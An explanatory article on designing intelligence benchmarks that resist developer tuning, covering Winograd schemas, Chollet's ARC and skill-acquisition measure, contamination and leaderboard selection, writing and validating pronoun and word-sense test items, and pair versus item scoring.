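# Benchmarks for general intelligence that resist developer tuning

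## What the test is for and how tuning spoils it

A benchmark for general intelligence is a set of problems that researchers use to judge whether a computer system can handle many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared it for. Some specifically test the ability to work out from context what a word or symbol stands for. The standard example of such a problem is a pair of sentences.

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
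- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second "it" is the suitcase. A *referent* is the thing that a word, name, pronoun or symbol stands for in a given use. *Context-dependent reference* occurs when the same expression has different referents or meanings in different places. The two sentences have the same grammar and differ in only one word. A reader who picks the right referent both times normally does so by knowing that an object doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

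A pair like this is called a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. The word that changes the answer when replaced, here "big", is the *special word*. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of such pairs, as an alternative to the Turing test.

Developers can raise a system's score on a test of this kind without much improving the ability being tested, which makes such tests hard to build and their scores hard to judge. *Tuning* is anything developers do, on purpose or not, that raises a score on one test more than it raises the ability the tester wants to measure. Storing the answer to the trophy question in a program is tuning. Giving the program a working grasp of how objects fit into containers also raises the score, but it isn't tuning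 because it improves the ability too.

### Levesque's case against the Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern agreed with Turing that behaviour is the right evidence of thinking and that typed English is a rich enough medium to show it, but they objected to the conversation. To pass, a machine must assume a false identity, because questions such as "How tall are you?" require it to invent a body. Conversation also lets a program evade questions. ELIZA, a program from 1966, convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, largely because a psychiatrist may do little more than encourage the patient to go on. In the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test, judges had five minutes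 per conversation, and the winning programs filled the time with jokes and canned small talk. Even after a long conversation, two judges can disagree about the same transcript.

A later case supports them. In 2014, a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa, convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human after five minutes of conversation. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz attribute this result to its facility for shallow conversation. Gary Marcus reprinted some of its replies to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program put off the choice and asked where he came from. When asked how many legs camels and ants have,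 it gave the same answer for both: "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" The shoebox question has only two sensible answers, but the program could avoid giving either because a conversation allows any reply.

Levesque and his co-authors wanted a test that covers a broad range of English sentences, that native-speaking adults pass easily, and that needs no expert judges. They also wanted passing it to be something we would call thinking if a person did it. They considered the captcha, the distorted number that a website visitor must read. It separated people from machines well at the time, but a specialized digit classifier could match people on it and be useless for anything else. They also considered a contest in which programs decide whether one sentence follows from another. That came closer to what they wanted, but "follows" was hard to define, and many of the questions needed only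 shallow reasoning. A Winograd schema avoids both problems by offering two named candidates, one of which is plainly right. The contestant cannot evade the question, and a computer can grade the answer.

This is arguably a test of general intelligence because working out whom a pronoun refers to takes knowledge that the text doesn't state. In an example from Morgenstern and colleagues, a customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, and then "he" goes either to the emergency room or to the police station. To choose the teller in the first version, a reader needs to know that stabbing causes serious wounds, that such wounds need urgent treatment, and that emergency rooms provide it. To choose the customer in the second, the reader needs to know that stabbing is a crime and that police take suspects in for questioning. Levesque and colleagues argue that using such knowledge is what people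 informally mean by thinking. They expected a successful system to need knowledge of space, time, physical objects, emotions, social life and much else, because the sentences can be about anything.

They deliberately claimed only that anything that answers correctly is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They left open whether it really thinks. They also set two conditions that turned out to matter a great deal. The tester has to give the test in a controlled setting, and the claim that a large collection of text would be of little help assumes that nobody has posted the answers on the Web.

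### How developers can buy a score

That argument depends heavily on the words "in people". François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, gave a general reason to distrust the step from people to machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can fairly call that person intelligent. The inference fails for a system that reached the same skill in another way. In the 1970s many researchers expected that a chess champion would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with none of that generality, and its builders had learned mainly how to build a program for chess. Deep Blue had taken a *shortcut*, a way to the right answer that does not use the ability the tester wants to measure.

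According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill in two ways, one of which is to supply prior knowledge. An engineer can work out how to solve an IQ-test puzzle and write the solution as a program. The program then solves the puzzle, but only the engineer has used intelligence. In the 1960s, a program named ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of this type in much this way.

The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. Its ability to generalize is small and never grows, but with enough examples it will play any video game well. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it,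 people well below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In his formula each task contributes, roughly,

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. He measures the quantities other than skill in lengths of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that produces a solution S to the task, and H(S | X) the length of the shortest one that does so when X comes free. With I₀ for the system before training and T for the best solution to the training examples alone:

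- priors = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] ÷ H(S), the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start
- generalization difficulty = H(S | T, I₀) ÷ H(S), the share still missing once the starting system and the training solution are both to hand

Experience is the total of new and relevant information that the system receives during training, on the same scale.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One developer studies the task and builds 900 of those bits into a system. Training adds 50 more, and the system has to supply the last 50 itself. Priors are then 0.9, experience is 0.05 and generalization difficulty is 0.05, so the ratio is 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. Another system starts with 100 relevant bits, gets 300 from training and has to supply 600 itself, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. Both systems solve the task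 and get the same mark, but the second scores nearly thirty times higher on Chollet's measure.

Testers cannot use the formula to score a real test because there is no general procedure for finding the length of the shortest program. Chollet also concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is impractical, so he suggests comparing only systems with similar priors. Testers can still use the formula as a guide to what they have to control.

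### Situations that are new to the developers too

Testers usually guard against memorization by keeping the test questions out of the training data. Chollet argues that this is too weak and distinguishes two kinds of generalization. *System-centric generalization* is a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations neither the system nor its developers have encountered. The second amounts to treating the developers as part of the system.

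Suppose a programmer reads the trophy schema and writes a rule that chooses A whenever A does not fit in B because "it" is too big. The program then correctly resolves "it" in a sentence about a piano and a van. This counts as system-centric generalization because the sentence is new to the program, but it shows no developer-aware generalization because the programmer had already worked out how to handle that kind of sentence.

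Chollet's recommendations for an ideal benchmark follow from this. The evaluation set should contain no task that the system or its developers know in advance. The tester should avoid tasks that a program can produce at will, because developers could improve their results by generating endless practice material. The tester should also list all the prior knowledge that the test assumes. To compare people and machines fairly, the test should assume only knowledge that people have and require no more practice than a person could get. Chollet takes two further requirements from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. Different researchers who test the same system should reach the same result, and the tester should establish statistically what success on the test predicts about success elsewhere. Lastly, the tester should state how much the tasks differ from familiar ones. A program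 that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs needs only "local" generalization. A robot that makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered needs "broad" generalization, and wholly new kinds of task require "extreme" generalization.

Measured against this list, the Winograd Schema Challenge does well on fairness to people, and its questions can be kept secret. But it does badly on priors, because nobody could write down all the everyday knowledge that its sentences draw on. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), assumes far less. Its tasks are puzzles on coloured grids, in which the test-taker infers an unstated rule from a few examples. They leave out language and real-world common sense, and rely only on a few notions that children acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

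The two designs reflect a disagreement about knowledge. Levesque's group wanted to measure how a system uses background knowledge, while Chollet sees acquired knowledge as the main thing that confuses the measurement. The position of Levesque and colleagues was a little unsettled. They said "so be it" if statistical methods over large collections of text worked better than hand-built knowledge, but they also held that statistics alone, with no world knowledge or reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. The definition of tuning suggests a way to resolve the disagreement. A tester has reason to discount knowledge that developers gather for one test, but not broad knowledge that helps a system with thousands of tasks, because broad knowledge raises the system's ability along with its score.

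ARC also has weaknesses, several of which Chollet listed from the start. He had not shown what a high score predicts, had no measure of how much generalization each task requires, and suspected that overlap among the tasks might allow unintelligent shortcuts.

### Four routes of tuning

The simplest way to spoil a test is to train a model on its items. Developers can do this unintentionally, because they train language models on text from the Web, which may include published test questions. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Knowing the exact items can be enough for a perfect score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a program that scores 100% on the published part of the foundation's newest test, a collection of small games without instructions, by replaying moves that people made.

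Developers who cannot get the test items can train on many similar tasks instead. They have a model invent puzzles in the style of the test, solve them and check the solutions. They then train on the successful reasoning and can repeat the process until they have millions of puzzles. The hidden puzzles then differ little from ones the model has already practised, so it has little left to work out during the test. The team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on such synthetic data.

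This can also happen without anyone outside knowing. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits. This is good evidence that ARC material was well represented in the training data. It does not show whether Google put it there on purpose, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues do not claim to know.

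A third method is to submit many variants of a system and keep the best, which exploits luck without changing the training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two models. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it launched Llama 4. Keeping the best variant raises the score even when all the variants are equally good. On a test of 100 two-choice questions, a system that guesses will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of 27 such systems will get about 60. If the variants really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real, but the part due to luck will vanish on a new set of questions.

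Hiding the questions gives only partial protection against tuning, because each score reveals a little about them. ARC competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that ARC's creators suspect this left the test overfit.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and build a *harness* for the test, which is software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They can build much of their own understanding of the test into this software. In trials for *ARC-AGI-3*, one hand-built harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

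### Discriminative power and saturation

*Discriminative power* is how well a test separates systems that have an ability from systems that lack it. If capable systems score around 95% and incapable ones around 50%, a tester can easily tell them apart. Once developers have tuned an incapable system to score 95%, a tester can no longer tell from that score whether a system has the ability.

A test can also be so hard that it doesn't separate the systems that take it. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, at least two of ten human testers had completed every level of each game, while the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. These results sharply separated people from models but gave almost no basis for ranking the models.

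*Saturation* is the opposite condition, in which the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. The Winograd Schema Challenge went from the first condition to saturation in about three years. At its only formal contest, in July 2016, the best of four entrants answered 58% of sixty pronoun questions correctly, according to the contest's official page (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*). By 2019, systems built on large language models answered more than 90% of Winograd schemas correctly.

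When scores cluster near a test's ceiling, the cause may be honest improvement, tuning, or both. Chollet and colleagues believe that the models tested on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had become better at reasoning and had also absorbed the format of the test, but could not say how much of the rise in scores came from absorbing the format.

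## Writing items in which context decides what a word refers to

A test of context-dependent reference can fail before any developer tunes for it, because one poorly chosen word may let a program find the answer without working out what the ambiguous expression refers to. The steps for writing an item are much the same for any ambiguous expression. The writer chooses the expression, writes a sentence in which context settles what it refers to, and finds a special word that can be replaced to change the answer. The writer then replaces that word and checks that readers now give the other answer. Finding a replacement that works is usually the hard part.

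### Choosing the ambiguous expression

Most writers use pronouns, since a pronoun can stand for almost anything of the right number and gender, but other expressions also work. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an online list of more than 140 schemas kept by Ernest Davis, includes some without an ambiguous pronoun. In one, Elizabeth moves her company from Sparta to Troy to save money on taxes, which are "much [higher/lower] there". "There" means Sparta if the word is "higher" and Troy if it is "lower". In another, Joe sees his brother skiing on television, but "the fool didn't [recognize him/have a coat on]". "The fool" is Joe in the first version and his brother in the second.

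Words such as "I", "here" and "now", which linguists call *indexicals*, refer to different things depending on who is speaking, where and when. The writer of an item has to avoid saying who is speaking, because "I" in *Ruth said, "I am cold"* can only be Ruth. In an invented example, Ruth, who has broken her leg, is getting out of Nadia's car, and one of them asks, "Can I [lean on/help] you?" With "lean on", "I" is Ruth, and with "help" it is Nadia. To work this out, the reader has to know what a person with a broken leg needs.

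Testers can treat a name that two people share in the same way. Suppose two men called Sam work in an office, and the one upstairs manages the one downstairs. Sam phones Sam to [request/approve] a day off. The caller is the downstairs Sam with "request" and the upstairs Sam with "approve". Names shared by very different things, such as "Java" for an island and a programming language, make easier items because the surrounding vocabulary usually reveals the topic. The same is true of many ordinary words with several senses, such as "bank". For these words, the tester asks which meaning the word has rather than which person or thing it refers to.

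### From first draft to accepted schema

Levesque and colleagues set four requirements for a schema:

- The sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two women, two objects or two groups.
- A pronoun refers to one of them but would also suit the other grammatically.
- The question is which of the two the pronoun refers to.
- Replacing the special word with an *alternate word* leaves a sensible sentence but reverses the answer.

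The last requirement guards against clues in the rest of the sentence. Morgenstern and colleagues point out that when a pronoun opens a new clause or sentence, it refers to the preceding subject more often than to the object. A program that always chose the subject would do well on ordinary text but get exactly one of a schema's two versions right. The two words don't have to be opposites. In "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't [successful/available]", the answer changes from Paul to George. The special word can even be a connective, as in "Pete envies Martin [because/although] he is very successful".

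An example from Levesque and colleagues shows how a draft can go wrong. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" could refer to either man, but Bill is clearly the winner because Frank would have no reason to envy a loser. The writer now needs a word to replace "jealous" that makes Frank the winner. "Pleased" is the natural candidate, but Frank could be pleased about either man's win. "Happy" and "overjoyed" have the same problem. Without knowing how the two men feel about each other, a reader can't tell who won from any ordinary word for pleasure.

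The repaired item makes Frank and Bill rivals: "Frank felt vindicated when his longtime rival Bill revealed that he was the winner." Now "he" refers to Frank, since a rival's victory would hardly vindicate him. If "crushed" replaces "vindicated", "he" refers to Bill. This version entered the published collection, although Levesque and colleagues thought its vocabulary was perhaps too rich. A reader who understands everything except the word "vindicated" may fail the item, which would then be a test of vocabulary.

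The right answer has to be obvious, but it need not be the only possible one. In Winograd's original example, a town council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they [feared/advocated] violence". A very strange council might refuse the permit because the council itself advocated violence. Levesque and colleagues accept items with such far-fetched alternatives, as long as an untrained reader ("your Aunt Edna, say") answers immediately.

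Item writers are not good judges of what ordinary readers will find obvious. In *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*, Davis describes an item that he had to withdraw after publication. Someone brings a flower pot out to the garage, and "it is full of [dirt/tools]". Several readers found the "tools" version unclear, since a garage full of tools is not much more plausible than a flower pot full of tools. Davis also misread a magazine sentence about letters that the novelist George Meredith wrote to "his great-great-grandmother". He first took "his" to mean Meredith's, although few people have a living great-great-grandmother. It referred to Jim Powell, who had found the letters.

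### Clues that give the answer away

Some drafts have the opposite fault and are too easy, because the special word alone gives away the answer. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]." The answer switches as it should, but only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can match the special word to a party and ignore everything else. Linguists call such limits on which words sensibly go together *selectional restrictions*. Swapping the special word protects against clues in the part of the sentence that stays the same, but not against clues in the special word itself.

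Weaker associations also spoil items. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]", either vehicle could be fast, but people associate racecars with speed, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. In items about people, randomly chosen first names avoid this problem, but famous names bring it back. One schema originally had Medvedev ceding the presidency to Putin because he was [more/less] popular. Davis changed the names to Kirilov and Shatov because a program could have searched the Web for which real politician was more popular.

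Connectives can also provide clues to the answer. People usually take "she" to be Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she ...", and Mary if "so" replaces "because". If "so" and "because" are the special and alternate words, a program that has learned this pattern could switch its answer correctly from the connective alone. Davis raised this concern about one of his own items in a comment in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, though he had no reason to think the item had this flaw.

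Levesque and colleagues also require schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large body of text should reliably give the answer. Davis checked doubtful items with a search engine. In one, Joe still loses to his uncle at tennis, "even though he is 30 years [older/younger]". A search for "uncle older" gave more results than "uncle younger" (14.5 million against 9.6 million), but "older" alone also gave more than "younger" alone (357 million against 93 million). "Uncle" therefore appeared in about 4% of the results for "older" and 10% of those for "younger", so Davis could rule out a special link between "uncle" and "older". He rejected an item about foolish mistakes in worthless books because "foolish mistakes" is a common phrase.

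These checks are weak. Davis warns that the search engine's counts are unreliable, and elsewhere he documented a case where the count differed from the number of results returned by a factor of 70,000. The searches also cover only a few words at a time, while language models learn much longer patterns. An item that passed a search check in 2011 may still contain clues that a current model can use.

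Writers can also overcorrect. In another of Davis's schemas, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of [ink/coffee]". Word association suggests the wrong answer in both versions, since "it" is the coffee when the word is "ink" and the pen when the word is "coffee". If a test contained mainly items like this, a program could score well by betting against the association. People may also stumble when association and reasoning conflict. In a draft Davis describes, someone blocks a doorway with a chair to keep dogs out of the kitchen. If the text ends "but it was too narrow", readers may struggle to see that "it" has to be the chair, because "narrow" suits a doorway better. The safest items are therefore ones where association favours neither answer.

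It also helps to hide the sentence and see whether the question can still be answered. In one schema, an actress changes her name from Terpsichore to Tina, and the question is which name was easier to pronounce or, in the other version, which was too hard. Anyone can answer from the two names alone. This is a defect in a test of reference, because the reader doesn't have to work out what "it" refers to, though Davis considers it an anomaly and not a defect.

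Relaxing the rules makes it much easier to produce items in bulk. In 2012, Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng published a set of pronoun problems written by thirty undergraduates, with 1,322 examples for training and 564 for testing. Their statistical system got 73% right, a high figure for the time. Looser writing may explain some of that success, since Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues note in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) that several of the examples are not Google-proof. They also found six training examples that closely resemble schemas in the standard collection. Developers who train on the students' set and test on the standard one should remove those six first.

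### Pronouns taken from books

Levesque and colleagues estimated that writing about 100 schemas would take one or two weeks, which they thought acceptable for a test given once. When a sponsor offered to fund regular contests, Morgenstern and colleagues judged the work too burdensome to repeat every year or two and added another format for the opening round.

A *pronoun disambiguation problem* is a passage, usually taken from a published text and sometimes lightly edited, containing a pronoun whose referent takes common sense to find. Unlike a schema, it has no special word, needs no second version, and can have more than two candidate referents or several ambiguous pronouns. In a passage adapted from *Little Women*, Mrs. March brings a mother some food while "she" dresses the baby "as tenderly as if it had been her own". The words "as if" imply that the baby is not hers, so "she" must be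 Mrs. March. Morgenstern and colleagues limited how often they would reuse one passage, since a single misreading could then lose a test-taker several marks.

Besides saving labour, the format tests whether a system can handle pronouns as they occur in ordinary writing, and passages from many authors may draw on knowledge that a few schema writers would never think of. But without a swap, nothing cancels the general tendency of pronouns to refer to subjects or the habits of a particular author, so the organizers have to choose passages in which neither reveals the answer. Published novels are also likely to be in a language model's training data, though usually without the question and its answer.

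One example shows how easily the test's designers can make mistakes. Tom hands over some blueprints and, "while his companion spread them out on his knee", walks toward the yard. Morgenstern and colleagues explain that the second "his" refers to Tom, but their own reasoning leads to the companion, because people normally spread papers on their own knees and Tom, who is walking, has no lap.

### Checking items on people

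Testers catch such mistakes by giving the items to people who haven't seen the intended answers. For the contest, Morgenstern and colleagues required at least three adult annotators per question. At least 90% of the questions had to be answered correctly by every annotator, and each of the rest by at least half of them. To win a prize, a system had to score at least 90%, or come within three percentage points of the annotators' agreement if that was higher.

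Three annotators can miss a bad item. If one reader in five would get a question wrong, there is still about a 51% chance that three readers will all get it right. With 21 readers, the chance falls below 1%. Before the 2016 contest, the organizers had 21 people work through 108 pronoun disambiguation problems and 89 schemas. Their answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time, and the organizers kept 60 questions of each type with very high agreement. In 2015, David Bender tested the published schema collection on 403 online workers, who averaged 92%.

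Human scores of this kind are the *baseline* for judging a system, and they depend on how the items were chosen. If testers discard every question that a group of people got wrong, the same group will look almost perfect on the rest, so a fair baseline needs new people who had no part in the selection. If people score 92% on an unfiltered collection, a system's score of 95% is hard to interpret, because the system may be better than people at reading the sentences or only better at guessing what the writer had in mind.

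A sentence can still be useful when people disagree about what a pronoun in it refers to. Levesque and colleagues quote an example from the linguist Hannah Rohde: "Mary scolded Sue. She kicked her." Mary may have kicked Sue as well as scolding her, or she may have scolded Sue because Sue kicked her. A tester could use such sentences to check whether a system notices that the context doesn't settle the referent. The test would then need to allow "cannot tell" as an answer, which the Winograd format doesn't.

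### The Word-in-Context test

Human agreement is harder to reach in tests of word senses, because people have to agree on where one meaning ends and another begins. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context test. Each item has two sentences containing the same noun or verb, and the test-taker decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bed" has different meanings in a sentence about rubbish on the bed of a river and one about a glass of water beside the bed. "Window" has the same meaning in "a two-hour window of clear weather" and in a sentence about an expanded window for catching thieves.

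Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took the sentences from usage examples in VerbNet, Wiktionary and WordNet, a large database that groups English words by sense. The correct answer was "same" if the reference work listed both sentences in a pair under one sense, and "different" otherwise. The test and development sets had at most three pairs for any word and never repeated a sentence. Half of the pairs in each set were "same".

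The raw pairs were poor because WordNet divides meanings finely. It has more than 40 senses of the verb "run", several of which amount to moving fast. The researchers therefore removed pairs whose two senses were close neighbours in WordNet or shared one of its 44 broad categories. After all filtering, 5,428 pairs remained for training, 638 for development and 1,400 for the test.

Four annotators then each labelled 100 test pairs without a dictionary. They averaged 80%, with individual scores between 79% and 82%. On a sample of the pairs that the filter had removed, two annotators scored 56% and 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the filter clearly worked. But people still disagreed with the reference works on one in five of the remaining pairs, and they might have done much better with the list of senses. A system that scores 90% may have used the training pairs to learn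 where lexicographers draw the boundaries between senses, and does not necessarily understand words better than people do.

Language models did badly at first. The best one in the original paper, a large version of Google's BERT, reached 65.5%. A much cruder method, which averaged the numerical representations of the words in each sentence and compared the averages, reached 58.7%. A program that only checked whether two sentences were broadly about the same thing could therefore achieve more than half of BERT's advantage over guessing. Researchers later reported that two much larger models, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, performed close to chance when simply asked the question.

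### Newer models and disputed meanings

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, suspected that the format caused part of the difficulty because it doesn't tell test-takers how fine a difference in meaning counts. They tested six open models of various sizes on two new sets, since models may have seen the original in training. One set has 2,798 pairs built from 20 words with clearly separate senses, including two shared names, "apple" (the fruit or the company) and "java" (the island or the language). The other has 1,185 pairs with finer WordNet distinctions. Its sentences still come from WordNet's published examples, so contamination is less likely but still possible.

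On the clearly separate senses, the models averaged 74.9% when they had to answer at once without a list of senses. With the list and a request to explain their reasoning, they averaged 84.9%, and the best model reached 96.1%. On the finer distinctions, the list raised the average only from 67.7% to 71.9%. The models averaged 92.7% when choosing a word's sense in a single sentence from the same list of clearly separate senses, so they evidently knew most of the meanings and lost marks in the comparison.

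The models lost most of those marks by drawing distinctions that were not in the dataset. Without the list or an explanation, they correctly recognized 94% of the "different" pairs but only 56% of the "same" pairs. In one case a model separated a social club from an administrative body that was also called a club, while the dataset treated both as organized groups. Human annotators then reviewed 140 of the models' errors on the finer distinctions and sided with the model in 76 of them. Taken at face value, their verdicts would add roughly 15 to 18 points to the models' average score. The true figure is probably lower, because the annotators had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and did not check whether any answers marked correct were actually wrong.

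Leading commercial models show the same problem near the top of the scale. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing the right WordNet sense for 4,861 words in context. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A year earlier, *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues) reported 83.2% for GPT-4o on nearly the same items.

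Part of that rise came from better answer keys. Philippov and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against three successive keys. GPT-5.5 got 85.4% on the original key, 91.8% on the 2022 correction that Meconi and colleagues used, and 95.6% on Philippov and colleagues' own correction. The gain over GPT-4o was therefore almost nine points on the 2022 key, and the newest corrections added the other four. GPT-5.5 had helped to pick out the suspicious labels, which might have favoured it, but Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, gained almost as much from the last correction (3.3 points against 3.8).

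Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the 363 suspicious items, and all three chose the same sense on only 35.5% of them. One sentence described a court ruling that found "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and the third chose the legal one. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, unanimous agreement rose to 63.1%. The items were deliberately difficult, so these figures are a poor guide to agreement on ordinary sentences, but they show that experts do not reliably agree on the answers to some questions.

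Merging senses also raised the three models' scores on the difficult items that survived the review, from between 65% and 68% to about 87%. Any merging raises scores by turning some wrong answers into right ones, so the researchers also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. This added less than 10 points on average, compared with 19 to 22 points for the original merging. The models' mistakes were therefore concentrated on the distinctions that also divided the experts. The researchers had devised the original grouping themselves, but three public groupings also raised the scores, to between 78% and 81%.

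A score on tidy examples may also be a poor measure of how well a model understands ordinary speech. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) describes a test of the word "just", which has one sense in "I just arrived" and another in "it was just a joke". Most of the open models did far better than chance on sentences the researchers constructed. On sentences from film subtitles, accuracy was 24 percentage points lower on average, even though the chance level was higher. The researchers think the subtitles were more ambiguous, but they also see a real gap in the models' understanding. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to know how often people agree on what "just" means in the same subtitles.

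### What each format can show

A word's sense differs from its referent. Two customers who say they are going to "the bank" may mean different banks but use the word in the same sense. Word-in-Context would count these uses as the same, so even a perfect score is not direct evidence that a system can identify which bank each customer means. A system may also answer "different" correctly without identifying either meaning, because the sentences concern unrelated topics. Requiring the system to choose one sense from a list avoids this problem, but gives it the possible meanings in advance.

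Another approach is to have the model write its own definitions. *SemBench* (2026) had each model define the shared word as used in each sentence of a Word-in-Context pair. A separate program then compared the two definitions, and a similarity above 0.5 counted as "same". This stops the model from directly favouring one of the two answers, but the score then depends on the comparison program and on the threshold, which sets how fine a difference in meaning counts.

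Winograd schemas give the clearest evidence per item of whether a system finds the right referent, because a careful writer can write items on which nearly everyone agrees, and swapping the special word shows whether the answer depends on it. They are also the slowest to write. Pronoun disambiguation problems are closer to practical tasks such as translation into French, where a pronoun's gender depends on its referent, but they lack the swap as a control. A tester who can produce only a few dozen items would do best to write schemas and keep both versions of each, so that a system has to get the pair right.

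## Scoring items so that word association does not pass

A tester who has written both versions of each schema can score the answers in two ways. The *item score* is the share of individual questions that a system answers correctly. The *pair score* is the share of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly. The same answers can produce very different scores under the two methods.

### Why the item score misleads

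A program that ignores the special word treats the two trophy sentences as identical, so it gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. Over a whole test it scores 50% on items and 0% on pairs. A program that guesses at random also averages 50% on items, but it averages 25% on pairs because it sometimes gets both halves right.

Now suppose a better system finds the right referents in 60% of the pairs and gives the same answer twice in the rest. It earns full marks on the 60% and half marks on the other 40%, so its item score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Its pair score is 60%, the share of pairs it can resolve.

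| System | Item score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the special word | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Resolves 60% of pairs, gives the same answer twice in the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Resolves 60% of pairs, guesses in the rest | 80% | 70% |

As the last row shows, lucky guesses still raise the pair score somewhat. But a tester can use both scores to find how often a system named the same party twice in a pair. It did so whenever it got exactly one item right, because the right answers within a pair are opposite. The share of such pairs is twice the difference between the item score and the pair score. In the third row it is 2 × (80 − 60), or 40%.

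### Pair scores and damaged sentences

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied pair scoring to RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model they had trained further on WinoGrande, a large set of schema-like problems written by crowd workers. On 136 pairs from the standard Winograd collection, the model scored 89.7% on items and 79.4% on pairs. On 284 pairs from WinoGrande, it scored 71.5% on items and 58.5% on pairs.

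These drops do not by themselves show that RoBERTa relied on word association. Any system that makes mistakes scores lower on pairs, because each pair gives it two chances to fail. A system that got 89.7% of sentences right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get about 80% of pairs right, much as RoBERTa did. The WinoGrande scores imply that RoBERTa failed 118 pairs. In 74 of them it named the same party twice. In the other 44 its answer changed with the special word, but both answers were wrong.

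Two control tests give better evidence of shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues removed parts of the sentences so that, in their view, nobody could resolve the pronoun properly, and then asked RoBERTa to choose between the same two parties. One control deleted both parties, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part containing the pronoun, "because it is too large". A system without shortcuts should get about 25% of these pairs right.

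| Pair scores of RoBERTa-large | Full sentence | Parties deleted | Only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd collection | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Winograd collection without 37 "associative" sentences | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |

The last column is the easiest to interpret. If only "because it is too large" remains, a system can use little except associations between "large" and each party, or its memory of the original sentence. RoBERTa did better than guessing in this control, but not after the researchers left out 37 sentences that crowd workers in an earlier study had marked as associative. In one of these, Sam has broken both ankles and walks with crutches, but "they" should be unnecessary in a month. The word "unnecessary" suggests the crutches because people describe crutches that way far more often than ankles.

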